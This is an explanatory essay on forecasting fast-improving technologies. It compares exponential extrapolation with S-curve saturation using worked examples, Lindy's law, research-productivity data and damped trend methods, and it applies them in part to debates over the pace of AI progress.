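# Extrapolation or saturation: two ways to forecast a fast-improving technology

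## Two ways to extend a rising curve

Technology forecasting means estimating how capable, cheap or common a technology will be at a later date. Forecasters often start from past measurements, such as the top speed of aircraft or the price of solar panels, fit a curve to them and read off its later values. The choice of curve can decide the whole forecast for a fast-moving technology, but it makes little difference over a decade or two for a slow-moving one.

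Take an invented series. A technology scores 1 on some index of performance when it first appears, and its score doubles every two years, so that after ten years it stands at 32. One forecaster assumes that the doubling will go on, which puts the score at 1,024 in year 20 and 32,768 in year 30. Another believes that the technology has a limit at 1,000 and draws a curve that bends as it approaches that level. The second curve gives 506 in year 20 and 970 in year 30. Yet over the first ten years the two curves run so close together that few real datasets could separate them: in year 10 the first stands at 32 and the second at 31. The blog essay Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the same choice with one rising graph and two continuations, one of which climbs past a level marked "High" while the other flattens out below it. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve.)

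The first forecaster takes the extrapolation stance and expects the recent rate of improvement to continue. The second takes the saturation stance and expects the rate to fall, usually because they think a limit is near. The question is which stance deserves more trust for a given technology at a given moment, and what evidence should move a forecaster from one to the other. The dispute over AI progress is similar. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, extended a series as an exponential, and *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to the same series.

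### Momentum and mean reversion

People who argue about these stances often borrow two terms from finance. Momentum is the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (Jegadeesh and Titman, 1993) found that investors who bought shares with good recent returns and sold shares with bad ones would have made significant gains over the next three to twelve months. Part of the first year's gain then disappeared over the following two years. Mean reversion is the tendency of extremes to fade towards an average. *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (De Bondt and Thaler, 1985) argued that investors overreact to dramatic news. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, it found that shares that had done poorly for three to five years outperformed over the next three to five, while past winners underperformed. The two effects can therefore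 coexist in one market over different horizons.

Both of those papers rank shares against one another, whereas a technology forecaster usually has only the past values of a single series. *Time Series Momentum* (Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen, 2012) is therefore a closer parallel. It examined 58 futures contracts on share indices, currencies, commodities and bonds, and found that returns persisted for one to twelve months and then partly reversed.

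The analogy between technologies and share prices is limited in two ways. First, a share price that has risen too far can fall back to where it began, but a technology's level rarely does, because engineers seldom lose the ability to build what they built last year. Its growth rate may still revert. Second, forecasters do not make batteries harder to improve by noticing that they are improving. Investors did weaken momentum in shares by learning to trade on it, and it had mostly disappeared by 2008, according to work by Benjamin Marrow and Stefan Nagel that Chicago Booth also reports.

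National economies are a better comparison, because their growth rates also revert while their output usually keeps rising. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers studied the historical growth of countries and found that fast growth seldom lasts. The NBER, the American research bureau that published the paper, infers that current growth is a weak guide to future growth. A country whose growth drops from 9% a year to 3% still gets richer every year, but a forecast that assumed 9% will soon be far too high. Pritchett and Summers add that their analysis does not imply that a sharp slowdown is inevitable in China, their main case, but they want forecasters to consider a wider range of outcomes.

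A growth rate can fall for two reasons. If an unusually high rate is partly due to luck or temporary circumstances, it should drift back towards what is normal for comparable cases. If the technology is approaching a limit, its growth rate should fall towards zero. The saturation stance usually relies on the second reason, and the S-curve models only that one.

### The exponential and the logistic

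The extrapolation stance in its simplest form uses the exponential curve:

y = y₀·e^(rt)

Here y is the level of the technology at time t, y₀ is its level at the start, e is the constant 2.718..., and r is the growth rate, the proportional change per unit of time. On an exponential curve, r is constant. The doubling time, the time y takes to double at its current growth rate, is ln 2 divided by r, or roughly 0.69/r. In the invented series, r is 0.347 a year, so the doubling time is two years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, notes that researchers call steady exponential improvement a "generalized Moore's law", after Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a computer chip.

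The saturation stance most often uses the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀)))

K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and, on a linear scale, rises fastest. r is now the growth rate at the start, when the curve is too far below the ceiling to be noticeably slowed by it.

How quickly does the ceiling make itself felt? Write E for e^(−r(t−t₀)), so that y = K/(1+E). Differentiating with respect to time gives dy/dt = rKE/(1+E)². Since y/K equals 1/(1+E), the fraction E/(1+E) equals 1 − y/K, and the derivative becomes

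dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate at any moment, r(1 − y/K), which is the original rate r reduced by the share of the ceiling K that the technology has already reached. The growth rate is still 90% of r at a tenth of the ceiling and falls to half of r at the inflection point. The table applies this formula to the invented series.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic's growth rate, as a share of r |
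|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 97% |
| 14 | 128 | 114 | 89% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 49% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 804 | 20% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 3% |

In year 14 the technology has covered about a ninth of the distance to its ceiling, and its doubling time has lengthened from 2 years to about 2.3, a change that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By year 20 the growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, but absolute gains are at their largest, about 87 points a year compared with a third of a point a year at the start. One observer can therefore truthfully report record progress and another a marked slowdown from the same data. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) makes the general point that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed and acceleration, and counts confusing them among the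 recurring errors in reading S-curves.

Arguments about fast-moving technologies often use charts with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line on such a chart, and its slope is the growth rate. A logistic starts as a straight line with the same slope and then bends towards the horizontal, without the S shape it has on a linear scale or any visible mark at the inflection point. On a logarithmic chart that runs from 1 to 1,000, the second half of the logistic's rise, from 500 to the ceiling of 1,000, takes up only the top tenth, so a reader who waits to see the curve flatten will notice the slowdown late.

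The logistic curve is symmetrical: it slows down after the inflection point in the same way as it sped up before it. A real technology may not follow that pattern. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* names the Gompertz curve as the other commonly used S-curve, and this one is asymmetrical. Its relative growth rate is proportional to ln(K/y), where K is the ceiling and y is the current level, so the rate falls from the start. Its inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling. Forecasters who agree that a limit exists can therefore still disagree about how early the slowdown should appear.

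Forecasters can also disagree about where the limit lies, which is usually harder to settle. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) forecasts the world's number of particle accelerators up to 2050 using four logistic curves, each with a different assumed ceiling, because the eventual size of the market is unknown.

### Performance, effort and adoption

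The curves so far have shown performance over time. People also draw S-curves on other axes, and much confusion comes from applying conclusions about one kind of curve to another.

A curve of performance against effort has inputs such as money, researchers, computation and energy on its horizontal axis. Teaching material often merges effort with time. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* labels the horizontal axis "effort" and explains that this "could be time, resource investment or similar". The curves against effort and time have the same shape only if effort is spent at a constant rate. Suppose total effort must quadruple for each doubling of performance. Returns then diminish steeply, and the curve against effort keeps flattening. But if total effort quadruples every two years, performance doubles every two years, and the curve against time is exponential. If spending stops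 growing, the curve against time will bend, although nothing about the technology has changed.

A true ceiling on performance applies whether performance is plotted against time or against effort, since no amount of spending can lift performance above it. The date of the slowdown does not carry over between the two plots, and a flat stretch against time does not prove that more effort would be wasted. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which it says levelled off at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody had sufficient economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. These two causes look the same on a chart of speed against time.

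An adoption curve shows how widely people use a technology. Its S-shape is easy to explain, because the number of possible buyers is finite. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected adoption data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had remarkably similar shapes. These technologies had all finished spreading, so the sample provides little evidence about those that stalled early. Some writers nevertheless put adoption and performance on the same axis. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting with neural networks, labels the vertical axis of its S-curve as technology performance, then gives the adoption rate and the number of news articles about a technology as examples.

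Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, tested whether the two curves slow down together. They gathered American adoption data for 18 products, most of them household goods such as refrigerators, videotape recorders and personal computers, and matched each product with the rate of improvement of its core technology (for the car, the internal combustion engine). Adoption started slowly, as it usually does. By their figures, the car entered the market in 1898 and took about 17 years to reach 10% of American households, about six more to reach 30%, and another five to reach 50%.

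Woo and Magee found that products built on faster-improving technologies spread faster. Adoption followed an S-curve, but performance kept rising exponentially even in the later part of adoption, when sales to new households slowed. This fits the theory that the technical character of a field sets its rate of improvement and the state of the market hardly matters. A reasonable competing theory had predicted a slowdown, because firms crowd into a new market and compete by making better products, then compete less once the market matures.

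The sample of eighteen successful products is small, and two features of the study probably favor its result. Woo and Magee measured improvement in the underlying technology, which serves many products besides the one whose market is filling up. They also measured performance per unit of price or of another constraint such as volume, which can keep improving long after the best raw speed or size has stopped improving. Still, the study is enough to rule out inferring that a technology has stopped improving just because nearly everyone has the product.

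Even among measures of adoption, Tankwa warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable. If the total number of installed solar panels follows a logistic curve, the number installed each year peaks at the inflection point, when the total is half its final level, and then declines. Forecasters can therefore mistake a fall in annual sales for the end of growth when up to half of the growth in the total is still to come.

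### Scores that stop at 100%

Some measures level off because they have a maximum. The share of households with a refrigerator cannot pass 100%, and neither can the share of test questions that a person or a machine answers correctly. A rising test score must flatten near the top, even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

Percentage scores can make steady improvement look like stagnation. Suppose a test-taker starts with 10% of answers right, which is odds of 1 to 9, and those odds triple every year. The yearly scores are then 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 96% and 99%. Plotted as percentages, they form a logistic curve with its inflection point at 50%. The curve nearly flattens in the last two years, even though the odds are still tripling.

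Changing the scale removes the artefact. The mathematics magazine Plus explains that a logistic curve becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the odds, and applies this to the Omicron variant's share of Covid cases in Scotland. On that scale, the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%. But at 100% the odds are infinite, and the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better performer from a vastly better one. If the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect performer will level off below 100%. The line is also straight only if the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, which needs checking against the data. On a sound test, a score that stalls at 60% is stronger evidence of a real slowdown than one that stalls at 98%, because an improving performer would still have plenty of harder questions on which to gain.

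## The case for extrapolating recent improvement

People who extrapolate a trend think a long run of steady improvement is better evidence about the next few years than a list of reasons it ought to stop, because whoever writes the list can't yet foresee how today's obstacles will be overcome. They seldom believe the trend will last forever.

### Obstacles already overcome

A trend that has held for decades has usually survived many problems that looked serious at the time. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, the co-founder of Intel agreed with his interviewer that the progress of computer chips makes a smooth line on logarithmic paper, but that the line hides many difficult engineering struggles. Extending such a line assumes that engineers will keep overcoming obstacles at about the usual pace, which is a weaker assumption than that there will be no obstacles.

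Lizka, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how arguments about rising curves tend to go. Some people point to the curve, and others reply that whatever drives it has built-in limits. The skeptics are often right about that driver, but then something unexpected replaces it and the quantity people cared about keeps rising. Lizka concludes that causal accounts of progress usually leave something out, often a deeper force such as the incentive to find another way, and that the success of naive extrapolation is therefore not just luck.

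Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely a record of this kind is to continue. Suppose a technology has overcome n obstacles, any of which could have ended the trend, and the forecaster began by treating every probability of success from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The chance of overcoming the next obstacle is then (n+1)/(n+2). After nine successes, that is 10/11, or 91%, but the chance of overcoming the next ten in a row is only 50%. The record therefore supports a short extrapolation much better than a long one. The calculation also assumes that the obstacles are equally hard, and engineers may well have solved the easy problems first.

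### Trends that become targets

Progress also helps pay for further progress. Sales of a better product fund research, and a field known for rapid improvement attracts investors and able graduates. But money from a growing market may matter less than this suggests, because Woo and Magee found that performance kept rising exponentially even when sales to new households slowed.

Chipmakers kept a trend going on purpose. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. According to the Computer History Museum, his article grew out of an internal document meant to persuade customers to adopt the newest chips, and the prediction went on to guide executives across the industry. Moore told Scientific American that companies put in the effort because they know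 they must stay on the curve to remain competitive. The schedule was easy to see in memory chips, where each generation held four times as much as the one before (1, 4, 16, then 64 megabits). Moore remarked that Japanese manufacturers, once they understood the pattern, could multiply by four as well as anyone. Industry roadmaps extended the schedule to suppliers of equipment and materials, who had to invest years ahead.

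The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* compares Intel's 4004 of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors, with a Xeon chip of 2014 that had over 5 billion. The transistor count doubled about 21 times in those 43 years.

Still, Moore's law is a weaker example of successful extrapolation than people remember. The original rate did not last, and Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. Extending annual doubling from the 4004 to 2014 would have predicted that the number of transistors would grow by a factor of nearly 9 trillion, but it grew by a factor of about 2 million. Mollick (2006) found the praise for the law "curiously out of place" beside its actual performance. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* adds that the law's meaning has changed repeatedly, which makes it easier to claim that the law has held.

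The target may not fully explain the improvement either. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore agreeing that his law was more or less self-fulfilling, but it also quotes a different view from Walden Rhines, a former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics. Rhines thinks chips followed an ordinary learning curve, in which manufacturers grow more efficient as they gain experience, as happens in most industries without a famous prediction to meet.

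A target can keep a trend steady only while more effort can still produce the next step. *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the industry would soon abandon its pursuit of Moore's law. Around the same time, according to MIT Technology Review, Intel delayed its 10-nanometre transistors from 2016 to 2017 and had already warned that conventional silicon transistors could keep shrinking for only another five years.

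### A limit without a date

Both sides agree that exponential growth must stop eventually. Gregory Lewis, in the same forum thread as Lizka, points out that a population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9% a year would roughly equal the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. This shows that growth has a limit, but it doesn't help forecast the next decade.

Even large differences in the ceiling shift the inflection point only modestly, but uncertainty about the ceiling that is small on a logarithmic scale can still span the whole period a forecaster cares about. In the invented series that doubles every two years, the inflection point comes at about year 20 if the ceiling is 1,000, year 40 if it is a million, and year 60 if it is a billion. A forecaster who knows only that some ceiling exists cannot choose between those dates.

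*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, centres on this gap. Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but he objects to the assumption that the curve will bend just when an analyst is looking at it. His examples include solar power, an AI forecast and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN kept predicting that the decline in those countries would ease, but the rates kept falling steadily.

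Alexander then places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI's capabilities will never reach some alarming level. If they say they understand what drives progress, he wants to see their model, including its figures for data centre growth and the speed of algorithmic progress, and an explanation of where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, he wants to know why they do not use Lindy's law, which he considers the default for black boxes. Under this rule of thumb, something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted already.

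*the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that anyone who extends a trend should explain what produces it. According to the post, nobody concludes from a few seconds of acceleration that a car will eventually exceed the speed of light, because people think about causes. Alexander would accept much of this. He says the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as with an epidemic whose rate of spread and susceptible population are known, and he offers Lindy's law only for cases of real ignorance.

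His default is also more cautious than simple extrapolation. Under it, a seven-year-old trend has an even chance of ending within the next seven years and only a one-in-four chance of lasting another 21. Someone who confidently extends the curve for two decades therefore also needs to justify that forecast.

### Deriving Lindy's law

The reasoning behind Alexander's numbers goes back to J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, who published it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Caves, repeats Gott's story of how he thought of it. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. Nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of having arrived in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's remaining life would be three times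 its current age if he had arrived at the start of that middle half, and a third of its current age if he had arrived at the end, so he predicted with 50% confidence that it would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The same reasoning applies to a trend. Let T be the years it has lasted so far and L its total length when it finally ends. If the observer has arrived at a random moment, the fraction T/L is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if L is less than T + s, which is to say if T/L is greater than T/(T+s). The chance of that is

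P(ends within s years) = 1 − T/(T+s) = s/(T+s)

Setting s equal to T gives a probability of one half, which is Lindy's law. Alexander notes that most people date the start of AI's "scaling era", when developers began to rely on ever larger models and more computation, to 2019. T is therefore seven years in 2026, and the chance that the trend ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%.

Alexander also says that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The mean is infinite because the chance that the trend lasts another s years, T/(T+s), shrinks too slowly as s grows. With T = 7, the next 63 years add about 16 years to the expected remaining life, the 630 years after that add another 16, and the total grows without limit.

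The forecast depends on whether "average" means mean or median. The 22% figure comes from a Pareto distribution in which the chance of surviving to a given age is inversely proportional to that age. To bring the mean remaining life down to seven years, the chance of survival would have to fall with the square of age, and the chance of an end within two years would rise to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Alexander's two statements are consistent only if "average" means median, the word he uses elsewhere in the essay. He says he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean in the case of AI.

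### When age is a good sign

The derivation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, and Caves attacked that assumption. In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agreed that the reasoning works for someone who knows that a thing is in progress but not how old it is. Once its age is known, the forecaster should start from their prior beliefs about how long such things last, rule out lifetimes shorter than that age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Gott's formula then follows from only one prior, which has no typical lifetime and in which the probability density of a total lifetime L is proportional to 1/L².

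A more intuitive argument gives the same prior. Suppose a trend runs a constant risk of ending at any moment, and the forecaster starts by treating all values of that risk as equally likely. Each year the trend survives makes the high values less likely. After T years, the chance that it lasts s more is exactly T/(T+s). So Lindy's law does follow from a record of obstacles overcome, provided that the risk is constant and the forecaster knows nothing else about it.

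We often know more about something than its age. Caves notes that Gott's formula gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. He also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six older than ten. For each one, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

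Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that the formula should work for the sample as a whole. He had tested its 95% range for how much longer a thing will last, from 1/39 of its present age to 39 times that age, on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The range was right in 295 of the 312 cases he counted as settled, or 94.55%. That is a good score, but the range is very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, it runs from about two months to 273 years.

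Gott accepts that better information can narrow the range. When Bill Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the formula predicted that he would stay for between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott used the American rules on presidential terms and the records of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 more days, a range that included the 2,795 Clinton went on to serve.

A technology trend's age can be a good or a bad sign for its future. Under Lindy's law, the risk that a trend ends in the coming year falls as the trend gets older. But if the technology has a fixed ceiling, each year of growth uses up some of the remaining room, and the risk rises. Caves recommends Gott's formula only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and AI probably does not qualify. Alexander himself says that forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, and that people who study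 them expect the current pace of scaling to be possible for another few years.

### Choosing the start date

A forecaster who accepts the formula still has to decide when the trend began. Alexander illustrates Lindy's law with a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and reads on a sign that one last erupted ten minutes ago. The visitor should expect another eruption fairly soon. Alexander concludes that the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. By that standard, a forecaster should count from the last change in AI's trend, which may not have been in 2019.

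The follow-up Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind modern language models. They include the transformer (the network design these models use) in 2017; training on human feedback and the first chatbots in 2022; and "test-time compute", which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, in 2024. By some measures, AI progress also sped up around 2024.

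| Start of the trend | T in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

A defender of Alexander's figure can reply that a trend can continue through a change of method. Chipmakers changed their methods many times while the number of transistors kept doubling. Also, if a trend's age is counted from its last change of shape, the next "end" could be another acceleration, so a 50% chance of a change within two years implies a less than 50% chance of a slowdown.

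Both replies are fair, but a forecaster who counts from 2019 to get a long T should also extrapolate the growth rate for the whole period since 2019. The record does not support a forecast that combines seven years of history with the faster pace of the last two.

There is also a selection problem. Gott's formula assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its life, so he would not apply it to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. People start arguing about a technology because it has begun improving quickly, so that moment isn't random either. The rate measured then may be unusually high partly by luck. If a trend's audience grows along with the trend, most people will hear of it late in its life.

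One remedy is to ignore the data that first drew attention to the trend and count only the years since. Moore's law does well by this standard, because the number of components on a chip kept doubling for decades after Moore pointed out the pattern, though at a slower rate. But the remedy shortens T, sometimes by a lot. A forecaster in 1971 who counted from 1965 would have had a T of six years, and the formula would have given the trend a 12% chance of lasting until 2014. That looks far too pessimistic in hindsight, but Moore's law is famous because it lasted, which makes it a biased test of the formula.

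### How much weight a trend deserves

In the forum thread, the commenter titotal asked Lizka why each new development should arrive at exactly the right time to keep the overall curve exponential. A series of S-curves has flat stretches, and nothing in Lizka's account limits their length. As evidence, titotal cited the "AI winters", periods when progress and funding dried up. Another participant answered that the winters are hard to see in a graph of chess performance. Lizka replied that the claim had never been about exact exponentials, only that a past trend should get some weight, because people who focus on particular drivers tend to overestimate the obstacles.

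Eli Rose found it hard to disagree with "some weight" but asked how much. He noted that an observer in 2009 who relied heavily on Spain's past growth might have badly mispredicted the following decade. Lewis would lean slightly towards an early slowdown as a general default. He thinks knowing the mechanism usually matters much more than any default, but he is not sure anyone knows it for AI.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who justified short AI timelines with straight lines on graphs, but admitted that such arguments were "pretty much all we've got". In 2026 its author added a note saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

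The answer to Rose's question can matter more than the details of either method. Suppose a causal model gives an 80% chance that a trend will end within two years, while Lindy's law gives 22%. A forecaster who weights the two equally gets 51%, and one who gives the model a quarter of the weight gets 37%. Rose also asked which kinds of trends extrapolation has predicted well. Hindcasts across many technologies can answer that, and the weight given to each method should depend on the results.

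## The case for expecting saturation

Forecasters can use Lindy's law to estimate when a trend might end without knowing what would end it, but those who expect saturation usually start from the causes. A technology can slow down for several unrelated reasons, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that none of them will happen. Suppose four independent causes each have a 15% chance of ending a trend within ten years. The chance that none of them does is only 52%.

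### Four causes of slowing

Physical laws limit how far some technologies can improve. A device that turns 25% of its energy supply into useful output can double its efficiency only twice. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives two other examples: sailing ships, which depend on the power of the wind, and copper wire, which can transmit only a limited amount. Physicists can often calculate such a limit long before engineers get near it. But the limit applies only to the method in question, so steamships are not bound by the limit on sails.

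The same effort can also produce less and less improvement, because researchers tend to try the easiest and most promising ideas first. The same lecture describes attempts to make phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in plastics, more efficiently from naphthalene. Scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies spent about 100 man-years on the problem between 1940 and 1958, and performance improved steadily. Another 70 man-years between 1958 and 1972 achieved little, and progress eventually stopped, although annual effort had fallen only from about five and a half man-years to five. Chemistry probably explains part of the slowdown. A naphthalene molecule has ten carbon atoms and phthalic anhydride has eight, so even a perfect process wastes two.

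Developers can offset diminishing returns for a long time by adding people and money, but the total supply of each may grow more slowly than the amount they need. Suppose 1% of a country's workers are researchers, and their number must double every 13 years to keep progress steady. If the workforce stays the same size, every worker would have to be a researcher after about 86 years, so progress would slow well before then. The 13-year figure is an estimate by four economists, quoted by MIT Sloan, of how fast American research effort must grow to sustain constant growth in GDP per person. Similar arithmetic applies to the money and electricity that go into AI.

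Demand can also run out. Once the pixels on a phone screen are too small for the eye to separate, buyers gain nothing from a sharper screen, and manufacturers have little reason to develop one. For a technology with many uses, this is probably the weakest of the four causes of saturation, because other customers may still want the improvement. Woo and Magee's findings support that view.

### Foster's advice to managers

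Richard Foster, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, based a theory of competition on diminishing returns in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Progress is slow while researchers are learning, then fast, then slow again as returns diminish. Foster called this S-curve "a new forecasting tool".

According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, managers can use the tool by comparing their own and their competitors' effort with the results. If each additional man-year yields less improvement than the one before, the technology may be nearing its limit, and the company should consider moving its money to a successor. One reviewer reduced the book to the advice that big companies must be "close to ruthless" in cannibalizing, or launching products that take sales from their existing ones. Waiting is dangerous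 because an established company can lose its lead during a technological discontinuity, which Foster describes in Consulting Magazine's *Guru Built for Destruction* (2008) as a period in which competitive leadership changes.

Plotting against effort keeps a cut in research spending from looking like a technical limit, but the curve is still easier to read in hindsight. A manager at Allied Chemical in 1960 would have seen two poor years, which could have been bad luck. The same MIT summary cites a 1992 paper in which Clayton Christensen concluded that the S-curve applies better to a whole industry than to a single firm. A company whose results are flattening may have run out of ideas while its competitors still have some.

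### Rising effort behind a steady trend

The best-known measurements of diminishing returns come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The estimate of that number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it includes money spent on equipment as well as salaries.

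Their leading example is Moore's law. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining the usual doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen to about one eighteenth of its earlier value. This figure overstates the decline if some of those researchers were working on other qualities of a chip, such as power consumption.

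In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy describes the same pattern in a variety of fields beyond chips, where each further improvement takes more research than the last. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and found that ideas are getting harder to find there too.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can therefore hide falling returns for as long as inputs keep growing. If the 18-fold increase covers the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, each doubling needed about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers then stayed fixed, and the difficulty depended on the density already reached, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last. The growth rate would fall by half in about 15 years, and ten more doublings would take about 43 years instead of 20.

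In this slowdown, density would keep rising forever without reaching a ceiling, but ever more slowly in percentage terms, so a forecaster can expect the growth rate to fall without believing in an S-curve. Diminishing returns had been present throughout those decades of steady doubling, so they do not predict a slowdown by themselves, but they make the trend depend on how long the inputs can keep growing.

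### Regression to the mean

Extreme growth rates also tend to fall for a purely statistical reason. The fastest growers in any group include many that have been lucky, and their luck is unlikely to be as good next time. A forecaster can allow for this with a simple formula:

expected growth = average + b × (recent growth − average)

Here the average is taken over comparable cases, and b measures how much of an unusual growth rate persists. Pure extrapolation sets b to 1. Setting b to 0 ignores the case's own record and predicts the average.

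The NBER paper by Pritchett and Summers estimates b for national economies. Using data on up to 142 countries, it compares growth in GDP per person in one decade with growth in the next. The correlation between adjacent decades ranges from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounts for about 6% to 13% of the variation in the next. The correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was close to zero. The best value of b is about 0.3 for a forecast one decade ahead, and 0.2 or less for longer forecasts.

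If a country has been growing at 9% a year and the historical average is 2%, then with b at 0.3 the forecast for the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 7, or 4.1% a year. Such differences compound. China's economy was worth $8.9 trillion in 2013. At its 2000–2010 growth rate, it would have reached $60 trillion in 2033, but Pritchett and Summers forecast only about $20 trillion, using regressions that also accounted for its income level.

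Professional forecasters seem to make too little allowance for this effect. When Pritchett and Summers compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014–2018 with each country's previous growth, they found an implied b of 0.48, whereas the actual value over comparable earlier periods was 0.26. However, fast growth persists more than slow growth. Between 1980 and 2011, b averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for the rest.

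Long extrapolations sometimes work. Denmark's income per person grew at 1.90% a year between 1890 and 1916. Projecting that rate 94 years ahead gives an income of 23,212 in 2010 (in 1990 international dollars), close to the actual figure of 23,513. Pritchett and Summers argue that Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave nearly the same forecast.

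Countries may still be poor evidence about technologies. A war, a banking crisis or a change of government can wreck a country's growth for a decade, but few events can do that to a technology developed in many countries at once. Poor countries can also grow unusually fast by adopting methods that richer ones already use, and this advantage shrinks as they catch up. Developers of a frontier technology have no more advanced version to copy. Woo and Magee's results suggest that a field's technical character largely sets its rate of improvement. If so, b could be much closer to 1 for technologies.

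If a technology is improving at 35% a year in a group that averages 10%, a b of 0.3 implies future improvement of 17.5% a year, a doubling time of about four years. A b of 0.9 implies 32.5%, which hardly changes the doubling time from its current level. Data on technologies could show which value is closer, but only if they include the failures. Pritchett and Summers used nearly every country with enough data, whereas a list of famous technologies leaves out many that improved quickly for a few years and then stopped.

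### Damping the trend

Business forecasters have a standard way of assuming that growth will fade. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified an existing method that estimates a series' current level and trend and then extends the trend in a straight line. Their version shrinks the trend a little more at each step:

forecast m steps ahead = S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × T

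S is the current level, T is the latest estimate of the trend per step, and φ (phi) is normally between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the trend continues unchanged, and if it is 0, the forecast stays flat.

Suppose sales have been rising by 10 units a year and φ is 0.9. The forecast increases are 9 units next year, 8.1 the year after, then 7.3, and so on. Total growth comes to 37 units after five years and 59 after ten, compared with 50 and 100 for the undamped trend. The damped total can never exceed φ/(1 − φ) times the last yearly increase, T. Here that limit is 90 units.

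For a technology that improves exponentially, the formula should be applied to the logarithm of performance, so that φ shrinks the growth rate. In the invented series that doubles every two years, a score of 32 in year 10 extrapolates to 1,024 in year 20. With φ at 0.9 per year, the damped forecast for year 20 is 244, and later forecasts never pass about 724. If φ is instead 0.9 per two-year step, the forecast approaches a cap of 16,384, which is nine doublings above 32. A value of φ therefore means little unless the forecaster also states the length of a step.

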